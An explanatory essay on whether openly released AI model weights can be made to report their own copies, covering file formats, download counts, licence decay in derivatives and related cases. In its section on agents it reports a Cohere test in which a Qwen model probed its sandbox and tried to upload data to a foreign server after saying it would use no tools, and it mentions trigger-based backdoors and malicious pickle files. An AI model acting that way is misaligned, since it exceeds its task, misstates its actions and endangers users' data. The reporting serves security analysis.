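# Can openly released AI model weights be made to report their own copies?

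## What would it mean for a model to report its copies, and who wants it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets anyone download its weights. The weights are numbers, many billions of them in a large language model, that are set during training and largely determine what the model produces for a given input. They are stored as ordinary files, which people can copy from machine to machine, and the developer cannot see where the copies end up. Whether a released model could report its copies, by registering itself before use or contacting the developer while it runs, is partly a technical question and partly a question of who would want it to.

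A weight file does nothing until someone loads it into a runtime, a program that uses the weights to compute a response to the user's prompt. One example is LM Studio, a desktop application in which the software developer Willison (2026) tried out a new coding model in June 2026. When a company keeps its weights private and sells access through a website or an API (a channel through which other programs send requests), it runs the runtime on its own machines and handles every request. After an open release, the user chooses and controls the runtime.

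*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others fit on a personal device. It lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all Chinese, among the most capable. It also cites a British government estimate from July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. So the copies that developers can't see include some strong models.

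Many users also alter the model they download. They train it further on their own data (fine-tuning), store its numbers at lower precision so that it fits a smaller machine (quantization), or average it with another model (merging). The result is called a derivative. Ornith-1.0, the coding model that Willison tried, is a derivative that a group called DeepReinforce built from Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. By the time Gemma 4 came out, according to Google's *Gemma 4* launch post, developers had downloaded Gemma models over 400 million times and made more than 100,000 variants. The legal definition of a derivative can be broader. Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the earlier Gemma models, it includes a separate model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly. A scheme to count every "copy" in the licence's sense would have to find such models, even though they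 may contain none of the numbers in the original file.

### What a developer gives up at release

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, reported that developers who publish weights "give up control over and visibility into" what their users do (*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, 2024). They cannot take back access or moderate use. Hugging Face, the best-known public library of models, can delete a file from its site, but people who already have the file can share it elsewhere. The agency's example was Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central party who could stop the sharing. NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good, and advised the government to keep watching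 the risks.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) went into more detail in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026. The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety and governance, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that releases the open-weight GLM models. They examined which protocols in an existing set of safety protocols assume that the developer can gate access, monitor use or roll back a release, none of which is possible with open weights. Under the heading "loss of visibility", they note that the developer cannot observe deployments, spot patterns of abuse, trace a particular misuse to its source or learn when somebody has removed the safeguards. A company also cannot reverse an open release, although it can open a closed model at any time.

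Tse and colleagues grant that even a provider with a monitored API has only a narrow view of what its customers eventually do with the answers, but that provider can act on what it does see. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face when the paper was written, and OpenAI could not recall any of those copies.

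A provider loses control of a model when it releases the weights, not when customers start customising it. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, an AI company that publishes its own open-weight models, describes an intermediate stage in which customers fine-tune a model that stays on the provider's servers. During this stage, the provider can still monitor usage, keep its guardrails in place and revoke access.

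Developers have said little publicly about tracing their models after release. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of the ten most-downloaded language model families of 2025, along with several image and video generators commonly used for deepfakes, and found no mention of any technique for doing so. They note that a developer may use such a technique without documenting it.

### Registering, reporting, recognising, blocking

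"Reporting" is a loose word, and people use it for mechanisms that do quite different jobs.

- Registration records who obtains a copy, at download or before first use. The developer gets a name or an account, and learns nothing about what happens afterwards. When Tse and colleagues suggest "controlled download for approved users" as a middle course between open and closed, they are describing registration with vetting added. The record is out of date as soon as one approved user hands the file to a friend.
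- Reporting, or phoning home, happens while a copy runs. A program sends the developer or an authority a message to the effect that this model is now in use on this machine. Only this mechanism would show where copies are running at a given moment.
- Recognition comes after somebody has found a copy and wants to know what it is. Casper and colleagues put its questions as "What model is this?" and what has been done to it since release. An investigator may look for a mark that the developer planted in the weights (how long such marks last is a matter of its own) or compare the weights with those of known models. No message goes anywhere.
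- Blocking stops a copy from working without permission, for instance by an activation check, in which the software has to pass a test, often against a server, before it will work fully.

These can occur together or separately. Activation usually combines the last with some of the others, because the server that grants permission also receives a record that somebody asked. But a program can check a licence file on the user's own disk and refuse to start without telling anyone, and a developer might receive a daily message from a copy it cannot stop. The distinction matters mostly for interpreting evidence. For example, a successful watermark test is evidence about recognition, but it doesn't show whether any copy would ever send a message.

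### What a report needs

To report itself, a running copy needs code that runs, a network connection, an identifier, a recipient, and a user who does not switch the reporting off.

Model weights are only data, so the code that reports copies has to sit in the runtime or in a program beside it. "A model reports its copies" is therefore shorthand, and the model's developer usually does not write the runtime that the user picks. Reporting also needs a network connection, and many users choose open weights specifically so that they can work without one.

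Everybody who downloads a given release normally gets the same file, so the file can show which model is running but not which copy. To tell two copies apart, somebody has to add an identifier, such as an account number at download or an installation number in the runtime. Derivatives make identification harder, and they also make it unclear who should receive the report. A message from a copy of Ornith-1.0, for example, could arguably go to DeepReinforce, Google or Alibaba. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many hands, across several jurisdictions, which makes it hard to settle who is responsible for a harm. It is just as hard to settle who should run the server that receives the reports, and for how long after interest in the model fades.

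That leaves the user. Casper and colleagues write that anyone who holds the weights can trivially disable safety tools outside the model, such as content filters, and a reporting routine in the runtime is a tool of that kind. Users don't each have to disable it themselves. Tse and colleagues describe how one skilled team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result for ordinary users to download, and nothing suggests that a reporting routine would be harder to remove.

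### The case for wanting reports

Some want to trace models so that they can respond after misuse causes harm. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an intergovernmental review of the science, says that knowing which model was involved can guide the response. It adds that this matters especially for open weights because they spread through channels from Hugging Face to dark-web forums. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares tracing models "in the wild" to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, which is useful even though a determined person can get round it.

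The fingerprint analogy is a good one for identifying a copy that someone has already found. The two documents go on to describe marks in the weights and methods for working out which model descends from which, but neither kind of technique can locate a copy that nobody has found. Reporting could in principle do that. But the people whose copies investigators most want to find also have the strongest reason to disable the reporting. Some misuse is careless or unskilled, and the British institute does value easily disabled safeguards against unsophisticated users. A reporting routine might therefore catch a few people, but it would be a poor way to find the rest.

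Licence compliance is a second motive, and some developers have claimed a right that seems to require reporting. In its terms for the earlier Gemma models, Google reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any usage that it reasonably believes breaks the agreement, and it requires a user whose licence it has terminated to delete every copy. BigScience's drafters point to a similar power in paragraph 7 of the *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a 2022 licence that forbids certain harmful uses of a model. To restrict a downloaded copy remotely, a licensor would first have to know about it and then have some channel to it. Google's terms describe no such channel, and the clause may well be aimed at copies that other companies host online, which Google could restrict by writing to the host. The BigScience drafters present their restrictions chiefly as a deterrent, and concede that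 in some cases the restrictions alone might not be enough. Tse and colleagues also cite research showing that use restrictions do not reliably survive when people upload derivatives.

The remaining reason, warning people about flaws, gets less attention but is perhaps the most persuasive. When a large share of applications are built on a few base models, a defect in one model turns up in every application that uses it. A company that hosts its own model can fix the defect for every customer at once, but with open weights, as Tse and colleagues observe, the fix reaches only those who choose to adopt it. A developer that knew who was running the old version could at least tell them. Here the interests of developer and user align, because a hospital or a bank with a faulty model wants to hear about it and has no motive to disable the reporting. But it would probably also give its address if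 asked, so registration or a mailing list would provide most of the benefit without any message from the running copy.

### The case against

NTIA listed being able to use a model without sharing data with its developer as a benefit of open weights, especially in fields such as health care and finance. It also noted that this limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse. The trade-off seems hard to avoid, because any report to the developer, however small, gives up some of the user's privacy. Even a message with no prompt in it would disclose which address was running which model, and when. Tse and colleagues worry a good deal about the lost visibility, but they still list private and offline use among the benefits of release, for data that must stay on particular premises and for places where the internet is unreliable. Requiring a report would shut out users in those places, while letting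 them skip it when offline would leave their copies unreported.

The objection with the most organised support is that users want independence from the developer. More than two hundred organisations, including Google, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July. They write that open weights let customers control their own data and avoid becoming "locked into a single provider". They admit that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but argue that prohibition is the wrong response. They do not discuss reporting. The signatories also include the makers of LM Studio and Ollama, two popular runtimes, and any reporting code would have to go into products like theirs.

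An episode in June 2026 gave the argument some force. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, and it switched the models off for customers worldwide. The department later reversed its decision on Fable 5. Another article in Lawfare described a loss of trust among users around the world that would be hard to repair, and reported that the defence contractor Palantir was urging its customers towards open weights so that they could "control their fate". The episode counts against blocking, because a copy that needed a server's approval to run would have been exposed to the same sort of order, whereas one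 that only reports would have kept working.

Some users object to much milder requirements. Willison (2024) disliked that the first Gemma terms required users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version", because one of the main attractions of running a model oneself is that nobody else can change it and break carefully tested prompts. He found the same wording in the Stable Diffusion and BigScience licences. Registration has critics too. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who is downloading their models, and that this would destroy "the core of open access".

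Google has moved towards these critics. The current Gemma terms no longer include the sentence that bothered Willison, and provide only that Google may update Gemma from time to time. For Gemma 4, Google replaced its own terms with Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence with no clause about remote restriction. Google's announcement, *Gemma 4*, attributes the change to user feedback and promises users "complete control over your data, infrastructure, and models".

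## Can a file of weights contact anyone by itself?

Google's promise of complete control would mean little if a downloaded model could contact its maker without the user's knowledge. Weights cannot do this on their own. *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* (Willison, 2025) quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on the open OLMo models, as saying that "model weights alone cannot reveal anything to their creators". Lambert was describing how many companies refuse to use Chinese models even on their own premises, although their engineers know this. However, a release often includes more than weights, and users often connect a model to other software.

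### From the file to an answer

Suppose somebody wants to run a language model on their own computer. The download is usually a folder with one or more weight files, a short configuration file that lists the model's dimensions, and a vocabulary file that pairs pieces of text with numbers. Then:

1. The runtime reads the configuration and builds an empty model out of its own code, with the right number of layers and a blank table for each set of weights.
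2. It opens the weight files and copies the numbers into the tables.
3. The user types a prompt, and the runtime uses the vocabulary file to turn it into numbers.
4. The runtime multiplies and adds those numbers with the weights, layer by layer, until it has a probability for every possible next piece of text. It picks one, appends it to the prompt and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.
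5. It turns the result back into text and displays it, or hands it to another program.

In this simple case, all the code that runs belongs to the runtime, and the weights only supply values for its arithmetic. Changing a weight from 0.37 to 0.38 might change a word in the answer, but no value a developer could choose would open a network connection, barring a bug in the runtime.

Some released model files contain more than weights. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares how the most popular machine-learning frameworks save and share models. Some formats contain only weights, so the user has to get the model's design separately, while others put the design and the weights in one file. Some formats describe the model as data, and others store it as code that can run when somebody opens the file.

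### Safetensors and pickle

Hugging Face introduced the safetensors format in September 2022 to replace formats that could run code. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025) describe its layout in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*. The first eight bytes of the file give the length of the header in bytes. The header comes next and is written in JSON, a text format that a person can read. For each tensor (a table of numbers, such as the weights of one part of a layer), it gives the name, number type, dimensions and position in the file. The rest of the file holds the numbers in binary.

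To load a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights at two bytes each, the runtime looks up the table's position and copies about 33.5 million bytes into memory. Somebody could write a web address into the header, but it would remain text unless a program read and acted on it. The format cannot store functions, or even the model's architecture. Casey and colleagues note that this might put some developers off.

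Pickle, the older format, comes from the programming language Python, where programmers use it to save almost any object to disk. A pickle file is a list of instructions (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025, *PICKLEBALL*). When a user loads the file, a small interpreter inside Python carries them out in order, and some of them import and call functions. This lets pickle rebuild complicated objects, but it also lets whoever made the file run code on the computer of whoever opens it. Researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that collect details about the user's system, steal credentials or give an outsider remote access.

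A weight file in pickle format can contact someone if the user opens it with a loader that doesn't restrict what the file can run. A reporting routine in such a file would behave much like malware that collects details about people's systems, so security scanners would have good reason to flag it. Users might not heed the warning, though, because scanners also flag harmless files. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, and found that it flagged 177 of 706 harmless models, about a quarter.

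Pickle is still common, although perhaps less so in new releases. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in about 45% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Repositories that offered models only as pickle accounted for over 400 million monthly downloads. Qin and colleagues found pickle in 929 of 10,023 (9.3%) similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The figures are not directly comparable, because Kellas and colleagues identified formats by file extension alone and included old repositories, which often keep a pickle file next to a newer version. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that most new releases use formats without code.

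Since November 2024, PyTorch, the framework behind most of these files, has by default used a restricted loader that lets a pickle file call only a short list of approved functions. Kellas and colleagues took the 1,500 most popular of 4,553 pickle-only repositories and traced which functions each model called, without running the files. Of the 1,426 repositories they could download and trace, 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that called a function the restricted loader rejects. Together they had 79.6 million downloads in a single month.

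A rejection doesn't indicate that a model is malicious. Many of the 36 forbidden functions come from ordinary libraries such as NumPy, which nearly every Python programmer working with data uses. The survey is better read as a measure of how often popular models need more than plain numbers to load, and most don't. For the remaining 15%, the user has to trust the file or go without, and sometimes a library makes that decision for the user. Flair, a text-processing library, turns off the restriction in its own loading function because its models would not load otherwise. Kellas and colleagues built a more flexible loader, which works out in advance what each library's models legitimately need. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test set and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones, so it reduces the trade-off between safety and compatibility but doesn't remove it.

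Casey and colleagues studied the move to safetensors. They followed 1,032 repositories that were older than the format and still active in 2024, along with more than 43,000 proposals from a Hugging Face tool that converts PyTorch files automatically. Adoption was growing, and many of the switches came from the tool, but most developers ignored its proposals. Some reported loading errors or worse performance after converting. The sample covers only older projects that had to change format to adopt safetensors, so it probably understates how common the format is among newer models.

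According to that study, anyone can use the tool to convert any public repository, even one they don't own. The converted file keeps the numbers but has no place for code, so it would not include a routine that came inside a pickle file. A developer therefore could not count on the routine staying with the weights, even when the users sharing the model had no intention of removing it.

Data formats do not guarantee safe loading either, according to Digregorio and colleagues. They examined frameworks that can load whole models, including their design, from files that mostly contain data. They found six previously unknown flaws, each of which would have let a malicious file run arbitrary code, and some of these affected the Keras framework's "safe mode". They also cite work by Zhu and colleagues showing that some functions in the TensorFlow framework could give a model access to files and the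 network while it runs. The six flaws affect formats that carry the model's design, which a safetensors file does not contain. A developer would also be unwise to base a reporting scheme on a flaw that the framework's maker will want to fix.

### Program code beside the weights

A file that contains only weights needs a matching model definition, the code that specifies how the layers fit together. Popular runtimes include definitions for well-known designs. For a new or unusual design, the user has to get the definition elsewhere, often from the developer. PyTorch Hub, a loading service built into PyTorch, lets developers supply this code. According to Digregorio and colleagues, each model sits with a script in a repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and a single command fetches the script and sets up the model. Some repositories on Hugging Face also include custom Python files, which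 the site's main loading library is meant to run only if the user agrees.

These scripts are ordinary programs with whatever access to the machine the user has given Python. One of them could send the developer a message every time the model starts. The documentation could disclose this, and a user who wanted to hear about security fixes might not object.

This arrangement is weak because the weights do not depend on the script. Anyone who knows the model's architecture can write another definition that performs the same arithmetic, and the makers of popular runtimes regularly do this for models that people want. A copy in such a runtime never executes the developer's code. People who make derivatives must pass on the weights, but they may leave out the scripts for reasons unrelated to privacy. The scripts are also readable text, so one careful user can discover the reporting and tell everyone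 else. The routine would mostly report copies run exactly as the developer packaged them, which might still be a fair number in the first weeks after a release.

The software around a model can also report without involving the weights. In July 2026, China warned of a "security backdoor" in Anthropic's AI coding tool. CNA's *China warns of 'security backdoor' in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) reports the allegation that the software could send users' locations and identifiers to Anthropic without their consent. True or not, the accusation was about a program that customers install. Software that serves open models may also send telemetry to its own maker, whichever model it runs.

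### Models whose answers other software carries out

When a language model is used only for chat, a person reads its text and decides what to do about it. In an agent, a program reads the text and acts on it. If the model generates a command to open a file or fetch a web page, the program runs the command and gives the result back to the model. The weights are the same in both cases, but the agent program lets their output affect the machine. If the commands can use the network, the model can generate one that contacts a server its user has never heard of.

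Cohere, a Canadian company that sells its own models, published an apparent case on 26 October 2026 in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*. Cohere disputes the belief, which it considers widespread among businesses and government contractors, that data cannot leave the building if the weights run on one's own servers. The model was Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. In *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, Cornelißen (2026) counted more than three million downloads since the model's release in late August, and many quantized versions.

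Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reports that Cohere gave Qwen3.8 a routine security exercise, to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead generated commands that listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had and read its network settings. It then generated a command to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. Just before the upload command, it had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. The upload failed because the test ran in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no internet access. On a developer's laptop, Cohere wrote, the request "would have reached the foreign server before anyone noticed".

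The behaviour appeared in fewer than one call in 100,000 across Cohere's tests. At that rate, a service handling ten million agent steps a week could see up to 100 such calls. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model produced a normal detection rule.

Nobody has established why it happened. Cohere says it cannot tell whether the behavior was deliberately designed or left over from training. TechCrunch cited researchers who think training is the more likely cause, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling of the TechCrunch article, explains how training could cause it. Companies train agents in thousands of simulated tasks and reward them for finishing. If Alibaba's simulations regularly saved files to Alibaba's own cloud,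 a model could learn to save them there. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that his company had seen odd habits in its own models too, and that intent is hard to determine.

Critics also objected that Cohere's follow-up tests steered the model towards the behaviour instead of measuring how often it happens unprompted. To find out what set off the upload, the company fed the model the beginning of its own command and sampled hundreds of continuations. Constantin reports that 23% to 36% of them included the address from which cloud servers collect temporary access keys. When Cohere added an option to the opening of the command, the share of continuations that named a host on its watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. The objection seems fair about the percentages, since they describe what follows once a network command is already under way, but it does not apply to the original upload,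 which came from an ordinary prompt.

Alibaba was not immediately available for comment outside business hours, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). Cornelißen notes that by 27 October it had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register. Cohere had a commercial reason to publicise the result, because it competes with Alibaba and sells private deployments to the kind of customer it was warning, but it also reported the low rate and the normal re-run.

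The behavior Cohere saw would be nearly useless for counting copies. The string was a placeholder, and the call occurred too rarely and unpredictably for anyone to infer how many copies were running. A successful upload would still have revealed the sender's network address to the receiving server. Cohere's case therefore makes it plausible that a released model, in an agent with network access, could disclose its location to somebody. The incident is poor evidence on whether a developer could train a model to do this reliably and only for that purpose.

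### Claims about hidden reporting in Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models are now so common that suspicions of hidden channels have become a political matter. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, put downloads of Alibaba's Qwen family at over 700 million. In August 2026 Viola Zhou of the news site Rest of World reported that nobody had ever publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese AI model, even though US officials cite backdoors as a reason to restrict them (summarised in Drecksler, 2026, *No security backdoor has been publicly documented*). Cohere's finding, more than two months later, does not clearly overturn her report, because a backdoor usually means something put there on purpose, and Cohere does not claim to know that anyone did so.

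The lack of a documented case is only moderately reassuring. Research has shown that developers can train models to misbehave when a particular cue appears, and an ordinary test may never include that cue. Willison pointed out in 2025 that as long as a model's training data stays closed, nobody can conclusively rule out that it would add backdoors to the code it writes. Anyone can inspect the weights, but the numbers are very hard to interpret.

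CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* describes tests by the security company CrowdStrike in which the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 produced insecure code about 19% of the time. Adding politically sensitive context, such as saying the code was for use in Tibet, raised the likelihood of severe vulnerabilities by up to 50%. This is a reason for caution about code written by such a model, but the tests do not show that anyone intended the effect, which could be a side effect of training the model to avoid certain subjects. Insecure code also sends no message to the model's developer.

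In a joint report with the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widespread in the American economy and that much of their use is hard to track. The two chairmen write in the foreword that a model can end up inside other products under a new name, and that tracing such derivatives is far harder than locating equipment like Huawei's network hardware, which Congress eventually paid to remove. They also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, so they would hardly take the absence of a documented backdoor as settling the matter.

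### Who decides whether a report goes out

A copy can report itself only through running code and a network connection. Whoever controls the runtime chooses both, and so decides whether the copy reports, whatever the developer intended.

Code that arrives with the weights does little to weaken this argument, because a user can decline to run it or use a runtime that doesn't need it. PyTorch's restricted loader also now blocks most unexpected calls from pickle files by default. But the argument overlooks users who never check what they run. Someone who copies a command from a model's web page and runs everything in the folder has formally chosen to allow the report, but only because they didn't know about it. A developer might collect many reports this way until someone reads the script.

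The case is harder when the model has tools. The model then generates the command that contacts the server, so the user cannot find it beforehand by reading a script. A program still has to run that command, and Cohere's sandbox blocked the upload although no one had predicted it. The user therefore still has control, but it depends on setting up the model's environment correctly, which can be difficult. After the Cohere story, Bartlett (2026), in *Your local model can't reach the internet. Its tools can*, tried several ways of cutting off a local agent and found that two of them "looked fine and did nothing".

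Many users also do not fully control the runtime. Those who reach an open-weight model through a hosting company leave that control to the company, and those who install a desktop application leave part of it to the application's maker. Either business could report for many users at once, and the model's developer could ask it to or require it by contract. This would cover only the copies run by businesses that cooperate. To get reports from other copies, the developer would have to take some control of the runtime away from the person running it. Schemes that encrypt the weights and release the key only to approved hardware aim to do this.

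## What can developers see today of where their models are copied and run?

Developers can learn something about where their models go even without controlling the runtime. Platforms that host the files count downloads and can ask people to identify themselves before downloading. People who publish derivatives often name the model they started from. Some runtimes also send usage data, but to the runtime's makers, not the model's developer.

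### What a download count measures

Developers who want to show how popular a model is usually cite its download figure on Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts requests for files on its own servers, and the user's computer sends no extra information. A large model may consist of dozens of files, so Hugging Face counts requests only for certain "query files", usually config.json, the model's configuration file.

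Hugging Face's download count includes HEAD requests, which return details about a file without downloading it. Programs can use them to check whether the copy they already have is current. Software that makes this check every morning could raise the count hundreds of times in a year with a single copy. The count can also be too low, since a company that downloads the model once and installs it on 200 machines might raise it by only one. For models in GGUF, a format popular on personal computers, each file is self-contained and Hugging Face counts them all, so a user who copies a whole repository with ten versions of a model adds ten downloads.

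Nobody can convert a download figure into a number of copies, because the figure may be too high or too low by an amount that depends on user habits the platform doesn't observe.

When a user loads an open-weight model, software on the user's machine may contact Hugging Face, naming the model and revealing a network address. This check is probably the closest thing to phoning home in the ordinary use of open weights. But the message goes to Hugging Face rather than the model's developer, and the model runs just as well if the user loads the files from a folder with the connection off.

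Developers get much less information about downloads than the platform does. Organisations that publish models can export a table of daily downloads for each repository, but Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* warns that these figures may count the same user many times. Publishers on the most expensive plan can also buy logs of individual requests, which Hugging Face anonymises first. According to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, the site roughly distinguishes dataset users by counting everything that one IP address fetches within five minutes as a single download, but it doesn't use this method for its public model counts.

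Even the cumulative download totals are not entirely stable. In the forum post *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user who recorded popular models' all-time counts daily reported that some had fallen, which should never happen to a running total. The user suspected that Hugging Face sometimes revises old figures.

### How many downloads there have been

The most careful totals come from *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study based on Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. These logs count at most one download per user, per model, per day. The study gives the cumulative total as 2.2 billion downloads in its abstract and 1.7 billion in its introduction. Of the 1.88 million models then on the site, more than half had fewer than 200 downloads each. The other 851,000 or so accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. A later snapshot, from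 October 2025, contained 2.14 million public models.

These totals leave out copies shared in other ways, such as through BitTorrent or on a disk passed between colleagues. They also aren't comparable with the figures for single model families. Fedasiuk's figure of 700 million Qwen downloads would be a third or more of the whole platform's total, but it is from a later date and may include repeated downloads by the same user.

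The study uses downloads as a proxy for attention and reuse, not as a direct measure of deployment. One of its examples is OPT-125M, a small language model that the developers of vLLM, a popular serving program, download repeatedly for automatic tests, although hardly anybody uses it for anything else. A limit of one download per day doesn't solve this, because a daily test still adds 365 downloads a year. The main analysis counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time, on the assumption that automatic traffic dominates after that. This filter gives a better picture of what is popular, but it leaves out people who still use older models, and a developer announcing a security flaw would want to reach them too.

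The study also shows that a developer can conclude little from the download counter on its own page. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the lmstudio-community account had the largest share of downloads at 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen. That account mostly repackages other organisations' models to run in LM Studio. Downloads of the repackaged models do not appear in the original developers' counts.

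In some of their analyses, the researchers credit the original developers by following the links from each model to the parent it names, and so on until they reach a model with no known parent. If a derivative lists several parents, they use the first, and if it lists none, the credit stays with whoever uploaded it. The method is sensible, but it depends completely on uploaders choosing to say where their models came from.

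### What gated downloads record

Some developers "gate" their models on Hugging Face, which means that visitors have to log in and agree to share their username and email address with the developer before they can download the files. The developer can approve requests automatically or one at a time, and can add questions, for instance about the visitor's employer or planned use.

Registration for a gated model gives the developer a list of accounts and whatever information users chose to provide about themselves. A company's servers can download the model only with an access token, a kind of password tied to an account, so even automatic downloads can be traced to one.

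The list of approved users would let the developer warn people about a flaw, but it is much less useful as a record of copies. Each account belongs to one person, who may have downloaded the model for a department of a thousand people or deleted it the same afternoon. Anyone with an email address can open an account under an invented name. The gate also applies only to the developer's own page. If an approved user uploads a quantized version elsewhere on the site, others can download it without answering any questions, unless the uploader adds a gate too.

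### Derivatives that lose their terms

Once a model has been copied from its developer's page, outsiders mostly rely on what later uploaders write about it. Many developers attach a licence, and some add rules about forbidden uses. If the uploader of every derivative kept these terms and named the parent model, anyone could trace a model back to its source without a message from any running copy.

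Many widely downloaded open models come with few rules on their use. In January 2026, Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face for *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. They found that 85.0% had an explicit licence but only 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy. Permissive open-source licences, which place almost no conditions on use, covered 61.4%. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the models' descriptions nor their licences refer to it, so people who download Qwen may never learn of it.

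A much larger study by Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, examines whether the existing rules survive. They collected the public information on 2,142,823 Hugging Face repositories in October 2025 and extracted 1,033,781 links between a model and the model it derives from. The links came from structured fields, written descriptions and clues in model names, such as a suffix that marks a quantized version. A program then searched the licence texts for ethical-use restrictions, such as a ban on using the model for surveillance or malware. In a test on 200 texts that a person and a language model had both labelled, 96% of the licences the program flagged contained restrictions, and it found 91% of the licences that had them.

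Xu and colleagues started from 1,916 models that had such restrictions and no known parent, and followed 133,812 descendants through up to ten generations. They found that the share of descendants with visible restrictions fell by half every 1.31 generations. At that rate, each generation's share is about 59% of the previous generation's.

They also checked whether the public record was good enough to decide which terms apply to each descendant. It isn't if the model has no recognisable licence information, or if the information on its ancestors is missing or contradictory. An outsider could decide the terms for only 38% of direct descendants. The share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth generations, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call the seventh generation the "governance horizon" because from there on the terms can't be decided for at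 least 80% of models.

That dip and recovery is odd for something described as decay. People may build further on well-documented models, while the first generation includes many quick uploads that nobody builds on. Whatever the reason, the low figure for direct descendants matters more in practice than the horizon, since most derivatives are only a few steps from their source.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues looked at PyPI, the main public library of Python software. They scored how restrictive licences were among packages that depend directly or indirectly on packages under the GPL, a licence that requires derived software to keep the same terms. The average score fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step of dependency and 0.42 after two, then levelled off between 0.30 and 0.42, so ordinary software also loses some restrictions. They attribute the difference to how reuse works. A Python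 package has to list the packages it needs in a form that an installer can read, whereas a fine-tuned model contains all the numbers it needs and works with no mention of where they came from.

Merged models cause a further problem because their parent models' licences may conflict. Merged models had a permissive licence in 6.6% of cases when only some of the parents had use restrictions, and in 4.5% when all of them did. The difference is small, and the age of the models may explain part of it.

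A platform could try to repair the record by filling in a model's missing terms from its ancestors. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, this had no effect on the horizon until the platform applied it to more than half of the affected models. It also can't help families in which no model states any terms. Also requiring every uploader to declare terms worked better, moving the horizon to nearly 20 generations on average when the platform enforced the rule for 75% of the models. Xu and colleagues also suggest having platforms keep their own register of which model derives from which, and putting licence information into the weights.

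Missing paperwork doesn't cancel anybody's legal obligations, according to the paper. But its figures probably overstate how well derivatives can be traced today, because they cover only public models on one site whose parent model could be identified from the page. They leave out derivatives that hide their origin and those that companies run privately.

### How Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 came out

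A well-known case of the second sort began in March 2026, when Cursor, an AI coding tool made by the American company Anysphere, launched the model Composer 2. Cursor announced the model as its own achievement. Users could reach it only through Cursor's service, so they had no weight file to inspect.

Within hours, according to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn looked at the requests that Cursor's software was sending and found the model's name in them, kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" is a common abbreviation for reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Fynn posted the finding online with the advice to "at least rename the model ID", and the post drew 2.6 million views. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees who examined the model themselves.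 VentureBeat's account is more specific, and both could be true.

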